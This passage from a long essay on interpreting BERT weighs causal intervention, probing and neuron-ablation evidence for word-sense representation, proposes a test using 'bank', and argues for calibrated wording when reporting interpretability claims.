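This is good evidence that some of BERT's states affect its answers in the way the procedure predicts. But the largest group contains less than 4 per cent of the dataset, and the researchers found it by searching for examples that fitted. Larger groups may exist, since the search was not exhaustive and covered only one place in the model. The swapped state might also carry something simpler than a relation. "Plants" is a general word in any sentence, so its state might carry only how general the word is, which could predict the same answers within a narrow range of nouns. The comparison with random effects does not rule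 this out.

### Whether this amounts to sensitivity to meaning

Titus agrees that causal evidence of this kind could in principle satisfy the Functioning Criterion. She objects to the 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues, which developed the swapping method further. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers. If one of the network's states holds the sum of the first two numbers, then replacing its value during the calculation for (1, 2, 3) with its value from (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

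In their main experiment, they fine-tuned BERT on sentences that combine words like "every", "no" and "not", such as "every baker eats no bread". It scored 88.5 per cent on a difficult test, compared with 46.3 per cent for an older type of network. They report that BERT's states partly matched the steps of a logical procedure for solving the task, while the other network's states did not.

Titus's first objection is that a successful match with a meaning-based procedure isn't enough. Researchers also have to show that it explains the model better than a procedure based on which words occur together. Her second is that this BERT had learned from labelled examples designed to teach it the very structure that the researchers then found. The result therefore doesn't show that training on word prediction alone produces sensitivity to meaning. (Titus describes the labels as hand-made. In fact a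 program produced them, but this doesn't affect the objection.)

The second objection is right, and it also applies to MoNLI. BERT scored 2.2 per cent on the negated pairs before it had trained on any of them, so it learned to reverse the answer from labelled examples. But a BERT trained on the negated pairs straight after its original training scored 96.7 per cent, while one that started from random weights scored only 62.3 per cent. The original training must have contributed something, probably knowledge of which nouns are more general than others.

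That doesn't settle the first objection. An older model scored 98.0 per cent on the same test when it started with vectors from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. With random starting vectors, it scored 35.5 per cent. So word statistics seem to contain enough information to work out which noun is more general, as we would expect from the Statistical Hypothesis.

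Still, the design of MoNLI rules out the simplest version of that hypothesis, in which the model relies only on how often two nouns occur together. Each pair of nouns appears in both orders, with opposite answers. "Flowers" and "plants" occur together equally often whichever comes first, so a model that used only this number would get half the examples wrong. A model could still use a more complex statistic, such as the variety of contexts each noun appears in, if general words appear in more varied contexts than specific ones. To test this, researchers could use pairs in which the more general noun appears in less varied contexts.

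### Interventions on word senses

Two studies from 2026 used interventions to investigate word senses directly. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied individual neurons in the small network inside each layer. They first measured how similar the neurons' activity was for different kinds of word pairs in nine models, including BERT-base. In all nine, one word in two senses produced more similar activity than two words with the same sense. In BERT, this gap shrank from 66 per cent in the first layer to 21 per cent in the last, measured as a share of the difference between the most and least similar kinds of pair. The activity therefore depends mostly on the word's form in the early layers, and BERT separates the senses more in later layers.

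They then looked for neurons whose average activity differed between two senses of a word by more than two standard deviations. In BERT, these made up 0.6 to 0.9 per cent of the neurons in each layer, or about 18 to 27 out of 3,072. Some of these may have met the threshold by chance. The study used 5 to 15 sentences per sense. With five, random variation alone would produce a difference this large in roughly 1 per cent of neurons, though with ten or more it would do so in very few.

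Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether these neurons matter by replacing each one's activity at the position of the ambiguous word with its average over the dataset. Their detailed results for separate senses are for GPT-2, not BERT. The table shows the change in perplexity, which rises when a model gives lower probabilities to the words in the text.

| Neurons replaced in GPT-2 | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
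|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Not selective | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons for one sense made predictions worse mainly in sentences with that sense, as one would expect if GPT-2 uses them. But the evidence is much stronger for sense B, because the change for sense A (0.55) was smaller than the change from replacing random neurons (0.64, in the opposite direction).

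A second measure was how often GPT-2 favoured words that fit the sense, such as "loan" or "shore" for the two senses of "bank". It did so 73 per cent of the time with all its neurons intact. This fell by 8 percentage points without the selective neurons, and by less than 1 point without an equal number of non-selective ones. This is close to the test needed for BERT, because it links a change at the ambiguous word to predictions that depend on the sense. However, it can't show that the neurons respond to sense rather than topic, because sentences about lenders and sentences about rivers differ in both.

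Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, changed the model's weights instead of its hidden states. They fine-tuned a model on a single example, such as using the word "glam" instead of "duck" in "A duck quacks", and then checked where else "glam" had become more likely. If the model treats the animal and the food as separate senses, the change should spread to "The duck led her ducklings" more than to a sentence about eating duck. They measured the spread as

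R = log [P_after(glam) / P_before(glam)] − log [P_after(duck) / P_before(duck)]

which is positive if "glam" has gained on "duck" in the new sentence.

The word-sense tests covered RoBERTa, ModernBERT and GPT-BERT, but not the original BERT. Across tests of word forms, senses and syntax, the paper reports that the changes spread along linguistic lines in trained models, while untrained models showed no such structure. In the word-form test, the method separated words like "teacher" from words like "taller" with a score of 0.89 in the larger RoBERTa and 0.52 in an untrained copy (chance is 0.5).

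The comparison with untrained models is an advantage over many probing studies. But the method measures how likely "duck" and "glam" are to fill a place in a sentence, so the change may spread because "quacks" and "ducklings" suggest similar fillers. That would show that the model groups contexts by topic, not that it has a state for "duck" that carries its sense. The simplest method of finding substitutes for "bank" has the same limitation.

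### Directions that mislead

An intervention can give misleading results if it changes the wrong direction or neurons. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the toy case's first two sentences, whose states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The water word and the sense always agree in these sentences, so the probe may well learn the direction (1, 1), which mixes the two. Removing that direction turns both states into (0, 0), and P(muddy) for the first sentence falls from 0.88 to 0.5 even in the model with v = 0, which uses only the water word. The researcher would wrongly conclude that this model uses the sense.

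Labels for individual features can mislead in a similar way. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a feature that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2, which was automatically labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The feature was active for 47.5 per cent of their inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "cell". Someone who removed it to study adjectives would therefore not be removing what the label describes.

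More powerful search methods may also find directions that have nothing to do with what the model learned. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks for a direction that, when swapped, has exactly the effect a theory predicts. Rozner and Shain cite work in which the method had a substantial effect even in models with random weights. Hidden states influence the output in an untrained network too, so a search over many directions may find one that shifts the output in the predicted way.

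Restricting the search to single directions makes meaningless matches less likely, but may miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. Allowing any mapping between a theory and a model's states avoids that problem, but also finds matches that mean nothing. Rozner and Shain present their own method as a way to avoid both problems. A more ordinary safeguard is to choose a direction using one set of sentences, test it on others, and repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights.

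### An experiment for BERT and "bank"

These studies do not directly test whether BERT represents word senses. Elazar and colleagues removed properties other than senses, the MoNLI model had extra training, and the detailed results on separate senses come from GPT-2. A direct test would use the original BERT, without fine-tuning, and sentences with a blank after the ambiguous word, such as "The bank by the river raised its fees because it was no longer ___".

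The first task is to find a direction for the sense. Researchers could collect labelled sentences with "bank", making sure that water words and money words are equally common with both senses. At each layer, they would average the states for each sense. Let d be the difference between the two averages and m the point halfway between them. A new state h can then be changed in two ways:

c = ((h − m) · d) / (d · d)

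h_removed = h − c d

h_reversed = h − 2c d

The first formula measures how far the state lies towards one sense, the second moves it to the halfway point, and the third moves it equally far to the other side. In the earlier made-up probe example, the averages were (4, 2) for the slope and (1, 5) for the lender, and the state for the bank by the river was (2, 4). Removing the sense gives (2.5, 3.5), which is equally far from both averages. Reversing it gives (3, 3) and swaps the two original distances, so the state is now 1.4 from the slope average and 2.8 from the lender average.

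After the change, the remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers compare the probabilities of words that fit each sense:

S = log P(profitable) − log P(muddy)

Using a ratio helps distinguish a change of sense from general damage. If the probabilities of "profitable" and "muddy" fall from 0.04 and 0.01 to 0.004 and 0.001, BERT has become worse at filling the gap, but S is still 1.39. If the two probabilities swap, S becomes −1.39. The result for one pair of words could be peculiar to that pair, so the test would need many pairs and many ambiguous words.

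For the most important control, researchers would replace "bank" with "hotel" in the labelled sentences and compute a second direction from the hidden states of "hotel". This direction would contain traces of the contexts but not the sense of "bank". They would then apply both this direction and random changes of the same size to the states of "bank". They would also repeat the experiment on a BERT with random weights. To check the software, they could make a change after the last layer, which should have no effect on the gap.

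| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reversing the sense reverses the preference in the gap, and the "hotel" direction does much less. | BERT uses information about the sense of "bank". |
| Both directions have similar effects. | BERT uses traces of the context that would be there with another word in the same place. |
| The direction works equally well in the copy with random weights. | The direction moves the output for reasons unrelated to training. |
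| Nothing changes at any layer, although a probe can read the sense. | BERT doesn't use this information for the gap, or gets the sense from other words as well. |

The last result would need a follow-up, because BERT can fill the gap by using "fees" directly. Researchers could set the attention weights from the gap to "river" and "fees" to zero in the later layers and then reverse the sense again. If the change at "bank" then had an effect, BERT could use the sense but normally had another way to fill the gap. If the change still had no effect, the information in the state of "bank" would look much more like the second number in the toy model with v = 0, at least for that kind of sentence.

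## How the two readings change the way results are reported

Most claims about BERT and word meaning rest on its outputs, on probes or on distances between hidden states, because there is no direct test of whether the original BERT uses word senses. Researchers can easily overstate such evidence with verbs like "knows" and "encodes", which suggest that BERT uses the information. They can also make the opposite mistake of treating one failed test as proof that the information is missing.

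### Published claims and the evidence behind them

Devlin and colleagues wrote that they trained BERT on pairs of passages to get "a model that understands sentence relationships". Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cite this phrase as an example of misleading terminology. An accurate description would have been "a model that predicts whether one passage follows another", which a model could often do by checking whether the passages share a topic.

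Garí Soler and Apidianaki write that BERT's hidden states "encode an impressive amount of knowledge about polysemy" and that "BERT can predict the polysemy level of words". Their evidence is the average similarity between a word's hidden states. The researchers used this similarity to work out which words have more senses, but BERT itself makes no prediction about the number of senses. "BERT" is also too general here, because the states of a Greek version no longer ranked words correctly by number of senses once the researchers had balanced the groups for frequency.

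The evidence supports a longer sentence: "In English BERT, a word's hidden states tend to be less alike the more senses WordNet lists for it, even when every sentence uses the same sense." The paper's abstract is already close to this. It says the states "reflect" a word's number of senses, which means only that the two are correlated.

In *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, Goodale and Mascarenhas make a stronger claim about adjectives. A skilled surgeon and a skilled carpenter are skilled in different ways, whereas a French surgeon and a French carpenter are French in the same way. The researchers compared sentences that differ only in the profession, such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon" and "Robert is a skilled carpenter". In all four models they tested, including both sizes of BERT, the hidden states of adjectives like "skilled" varied more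 with the profession than those of adjectives like "French". This contrast disappeared when the sentences differed only in the person's name.

They also trained linear probes to predict an adjective's final hidden state from its starting vector, with or without the noun's starting vector. Adding the noun's vector improved the predictions for adjectives like "skilled" but not for adjectives like "French". They conclude that models like BERT "discover, on their own, a rather sophisticated context-sensitive structure".

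"On their own" is fair, since nobody gave BERT a theory of adjectives. "Discover" goes further than the evidence, because neither similarities nor probes can show that BERT uses the distinction. One of the theory's predictions also failed. Some linguists argue that "gun" has to take on a wider meaning in "fake gun", because a fake gun isn't a gun. If so, a noun's hidden states should vary most after adjectives like "fake", but in the larger BERT they varied about equally after every type of adjective. It would be safer to say that BERT's hidden state for "skilled" depends more on the noun after it than its hidden state for "French" does.

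Gawin's title, *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, errs in the other direction, because "Not Emergent" implies that BERT's original training produced no representation of relations such as part and whole. A probe could identify the type of relation from the start marker's hidden states even though those states did not cluster by type. The evidence supports only the claim that the start marker's hidden states do not cluster by type of relation before fine-tuning.

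Coenen and colleagues are more careful when they report "evidence of a fine-grained geometric representation of word senses". "Evidence of" leaves the matter open, and "geometric" means that the evidence concerns positions and distances. "Representation" could still have either the loose or the strong meaning.

"Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" describes BERT's representation of word senses as "fine-grained", but the finer detail may reflect differences in context more than differences in sense. In the paper's plot of BERT's hidden states for "die", three meanings of the word form separate clusters, and the states within one cluster are arranged roughly by how many people died. Dictionaries don't list separate senses for the death of one person and the death of hundreds.

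The same paper shows that a strong verb such as "encode" need not mislead readers if it is defined. To study grammar, Coenen and colleagues took the 144 attention weights that BERT-base computes from one word to another, one for each head in each layer. They stated that if a linear classifier could reliably identify a grammatical relation from these weights, it would be reasonable to say that the weights encode it. One can object to this definition, but it makes clear what "encode" means here. Their classifier was right 85.8 per cent of the time about whether two words were grammatically related.

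### The case for stricter wording

Bender and Koller argue that applying words like "understand" and "comprehend" to BERT is a gross overclaim if the words refer to what people do. If they are technical terms, researchers should define them. Bender and Koller worry that careless use of these words in academic papers feeds hype in the press, where readers are unlikely to know a technical meaning.

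"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out that intention. The paper argues that a system trained only on text can't learn this relation. In its thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable between two English speakers and learns to predict their replies. The octopus can pass for one of them in small talk. But when the other asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

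By this definition, BERT would not understand "bank" even if it passed every output test. But the argument leaves open whether BERT knows the word's senses, on either reading of that claim. A model could separate river banks from financial banks, and use the difference to fill gaps, without connecting either sense to anything outside the text. Someone who cites Bender and Koller to show that BERT confuses word senses therefore overstates their conclusion.

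Elazar and colleagues raise a narrower concern, calling for more scrutiny of claims that draw "behavioral or causal conclusions from probing results". Phrase boundaries are a good example, because probes could detect them but BERT's output step hardly used them. Negative claims need the same scrutiny, including one of their own. They describe phrase boundaries as something "which the model does not make use of when predicting tokens", but they had changed only the last layer, and they later suggest that BERT may process this information in earlier layers.

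*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general standard for such claims. It matches typical verbs to three levels of evidence from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation. The table applies the levels to "bank".

| Level | Question | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the hidden states of "bank" vary with its sense? | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable" |
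| Intervention | Does changing those states change BERT's outputs, on average? | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | In this particular sentence, would a different state have led to a different output? | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores" |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues applied this scale to 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording belonged to a higher level than the method. Of the 36 claims based on observation alone, 23 used wording from the highest level. The mismatch was as common in the body of a paper as in its abstract, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

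These figures are rough, because language models did the labelling, with some human checks, and the labels for how strong a claim was were only moderately consistent. The study also counted "may encode" the same as "encodes". The share falls to 47 per cent without the cases that depend only on conventional phrasing, such as "the circuit" for a circuit that may not be the only one. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

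The highest level is also open to question. Researchers can run BERT again on the same sentence with one state changed, whereas nobody can go back and give a patient a different treatment under the same conditions. For BERT, the counterfactual question therefore seems no harder than the interventional one. Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual also requires deciding what else to hold fixed. If a changed state of "bank" affects the later states of "river", and these affect the gap, researchers have to decide whether to count that route as part of the effect.

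"Encodes" also probably doesn't belong on the highest level, since many researchers use it to mean that a probe can read something. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this, and complain that readers can't tell which meaning a writer intends. A one-sentence definition like the one Coenen and colleagues gave would solve the problem without banning the verb.

They also warn that a label such as "honesty" for a feature of a model depends on the examples researchers compared. If the honest examples were also more formal, "formality" would fit equally well. Similarly, a direction that separates sentences about river banks from sentences about lenders could be called "sense of *bank*" or "outdoor topics". A report should therefore describe the sentences researchers used to find the direction and say whether the label still fit sentences whose topic didn't match the word's sense.

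### The case against too much caution

Stricter wording can't just mean more negative wording. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that researchers often respond to hype by understating what systems can do. One common way is to cite an old model's failures as if they applied to current models.

Bowman's main example is BERT. In a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, he found that five studied only BERT and none studied a model released after summer 2019. But newer models could give very different results. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with a very similar architecture, scored 96 per cent. In 2026, BERT's failure with "A robin is not a ___" is even weaker evidence for a claim such as "language models ignore negation".

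Bowman also criticises conclusions drawn from tests made up of items that a particular model got wrong. It is always possible to build a test on which an imperfect model scores zero, and similar models will probably do badly on it too, so their scores are little evidence of how capable they are. The same problem affected the word-sense items that Meconi and colleagues chose because specialised systems had failed on them.

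His rule is that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether the test was set up to trick it or a similar model. He applies the rule only to failures because developers try to carry successes over to the next model, but not failures.

That asymmetry makes sense for task performance, but less sense for hidden states. Developers don't usually try to preserve the geometry of an older model's states, and similarities between RoBERTa's states worked less well than BERT's for finding rare senses. A positive finding about BERT's hidden states may not apply to its successors either, so the report should name the model in both cases.

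A model that fails a test may be able to pass it under other conditions. BERT failed on nearly all the negated sentence pairs in MoNLI until it was trained on examples. That failure supports the claim that this version of BERT ignored negation on this test, but not the claim that BERT can't handle negation. Researchers who conclude that a model lacks an ability should also report what else they tried, such as other wordings, other layers or a small amount of training.

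Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say the system doesn't understand language. The company may then also ignore them when they correctly say the system is biased.

Better tests would make both kinds of error less likely. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the extent to which a score is evidence about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Only 53.4 per cent of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

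Bean and colleagues recommend separating the target ability from other things that a test requires. In the Word-in-Context task, for example, a model may often need only to compare the topics of the two sentences, which can make its score too high. They also recommend checking whether errors have an unrelated cause, since such errors can make a score too low. BERT may have ranked "trees" above "vehicles" after "Cars are" because a bare noun is unusual there. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reminds reviewers that popular benchmarks can still have such problems.

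The lack of statistics matters for word senses too. Garí Soler and Apidianaki's classifier scored 2 percentage points higher with BERT's similarities than with word frequency. But with only 126 test words, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so BERT's similarities could be better than frequency, equally good or slightly worse.

### Where the wording has practical consequences

In search, describing BERT with a strong verb can lead to a bad decision. Google wrote of BERT's "ability to understand the intent behind your search", a phrase that Bender and Koller criticise. Many search systems turn the query and each document into vectors and rank the documents by cosine similarity. A probe can often detect a distinction that hardly affects this similarity, so a developer who reads that BERT "encodes word senses" might be misled into expecting such a system to keep river banks and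 financial banks apart.

In the toy case with a large number for water words, a search system could rank the wrong sense first even though the second number of each vector gives the sense correctly. Suppose a query about a slope by a river has the vector (10, 1), a document about a lender by a river has (10, −1), and a document about a mossy slope has (−10, 1). The documents' similarities to the query are 0.98 and −0.98, so the system ranks the one about the lender first.

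If the developer divides the first number by 100, the vectors become (0.1, 1), (0.1, −1) and (−0.1, 1). The two similarities swap, and the slope comes first. The developer would have learned from "A probe can read the sense from these vectors" that the information was there but might need a step like this. After reading "The vectors don't capture word senses", the developer might have given up on a model that needed only a small adjustment.

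Researchers can measure how a word's meaning changes over time by running BERT on texts from two periods, averaging the word's hidden states in each, and treating the distance between the averages as a measure of change. But the averages can also differ because the word's existing senses have become more or less common. Suppose that "bank" has the state (1, 0) whenever it means a lender and (0, 1) whenever it means a slope. If it means a slope in 10 per cent of its uses in the earlier texts and 40 per cent in the later ones, the averages are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), and their cosine similarity is only 0.89.

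BERT's average state for "bank" could differ between an earlier and a later archive because people began to use the word differently, or because the later archive contains more geology journals. Reporting that the average state differs is accurate in either case, while reporting that "the meaning of 'bank' changed" is accurate only in the first. Researchers could check whether both archives contain the same proportions of each kind of text, and whether the average states of words with stable meanings differ as much. BERT also learned mostly from modern text, so it may treat an old use of a word as a modern one.

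Psychologists and linguists also use models like BERT as evidence about human word knowledge. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, Lake and Murphy agree that such models predict people's judgements of word similarity fairly well, but argue that a theory of how people represent meaning has to explain much more. For example, a listener who hears "That knife is dirty" at dinner may fetch a clean one, which requires connecting the words to an object on the table and recognising an unspoken request.

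Haber and Poesio's correlation of 0.69 between BERT's similarities and people's ratings therefore supports the claim that BERT's similarities partly predict human ratings. That is enough for some purposes, such as choosing sentences for an experiment. The correlation doesn't support the claim that people store word senses the way BERT does, because two systems can agree about which uses are similar for different reasons, just as the two toy models gave the same outputs for some sentences.

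Goodale and Mascarenhas suggest that BERT's hidden states may share properties with the representations that linguists propose for people. Their result can also be used more modestly, as evidence about what a learner can get from text. If training led BERT to process "skilled" and "French" differently, a learner doesn't need a built-in rule to pick up that difference. But BERT learned from 3.3 billion words, far more than a child hears, so this wouldn't show that children learn it the same way.

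### A short scheme for reporting

Most of these problems would be easier to spot if researchers answered the same few questions about each claim they make about word meaning. The table applies these questions to three studies of BERT: a test of the words it substitutes for a given word, a test of its hidden states, and an intervention.

| Question | Mosolova and colleagues, substitutes | Coenen and colleagues, nearest centroid | Elazar and colleagues, removal |
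|---|---|---|---|
| Which model and layer? | BERT-large, outputs | BERT-base, last layer | BERT-base, last layer |
| Was it fine-tuned? | No | No | No |
| Where do the labels come from? | WordNet senses in SemCor, for scoring only | WordNet senses in SemCor | Parts of speech in a collection of analysed English sentences |
| What were the baselines? | One group per word | Most frequent sense; ELMo | Removing the same number of random directions |
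| Did the study test use? | No | No | Yes, but only at the output step |
| What is the strongest wording? | Grouping by substitutes "did not match" WordNet's senses better than the baseline | Senses "can be read from" the states | The output step "uses" parts of speech or something closely tied to them |

Which verb is accurate depends mainly on whether the study tested if BERT uses the information. Output tests support saying that BERT "predicts" or "completes", as long as the report names the type of sentence tested. It is usually accurate to say that distances between hidden states "vary with" meaning, or that meaning "can be read from" hidden states when a probe succeeds. "Uses" is justified only if an intervention has a larger effect than random changes of the same size.

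Researchers should use "represents" in the strong sense only after an intervention has also worked on new sentences, they have ruled out the most plausible alternatives, such as topic, and they have shown that correcting a wrong state corrects the output. "Knows" and "understands" don't correspond to any one kind of evidence, so authors who use them should say which reading they mean. If a title has no room for a definition, "Word senses can be read from BERT's hidden states" can replace "BERT knows the senses of words" and is not much longer.
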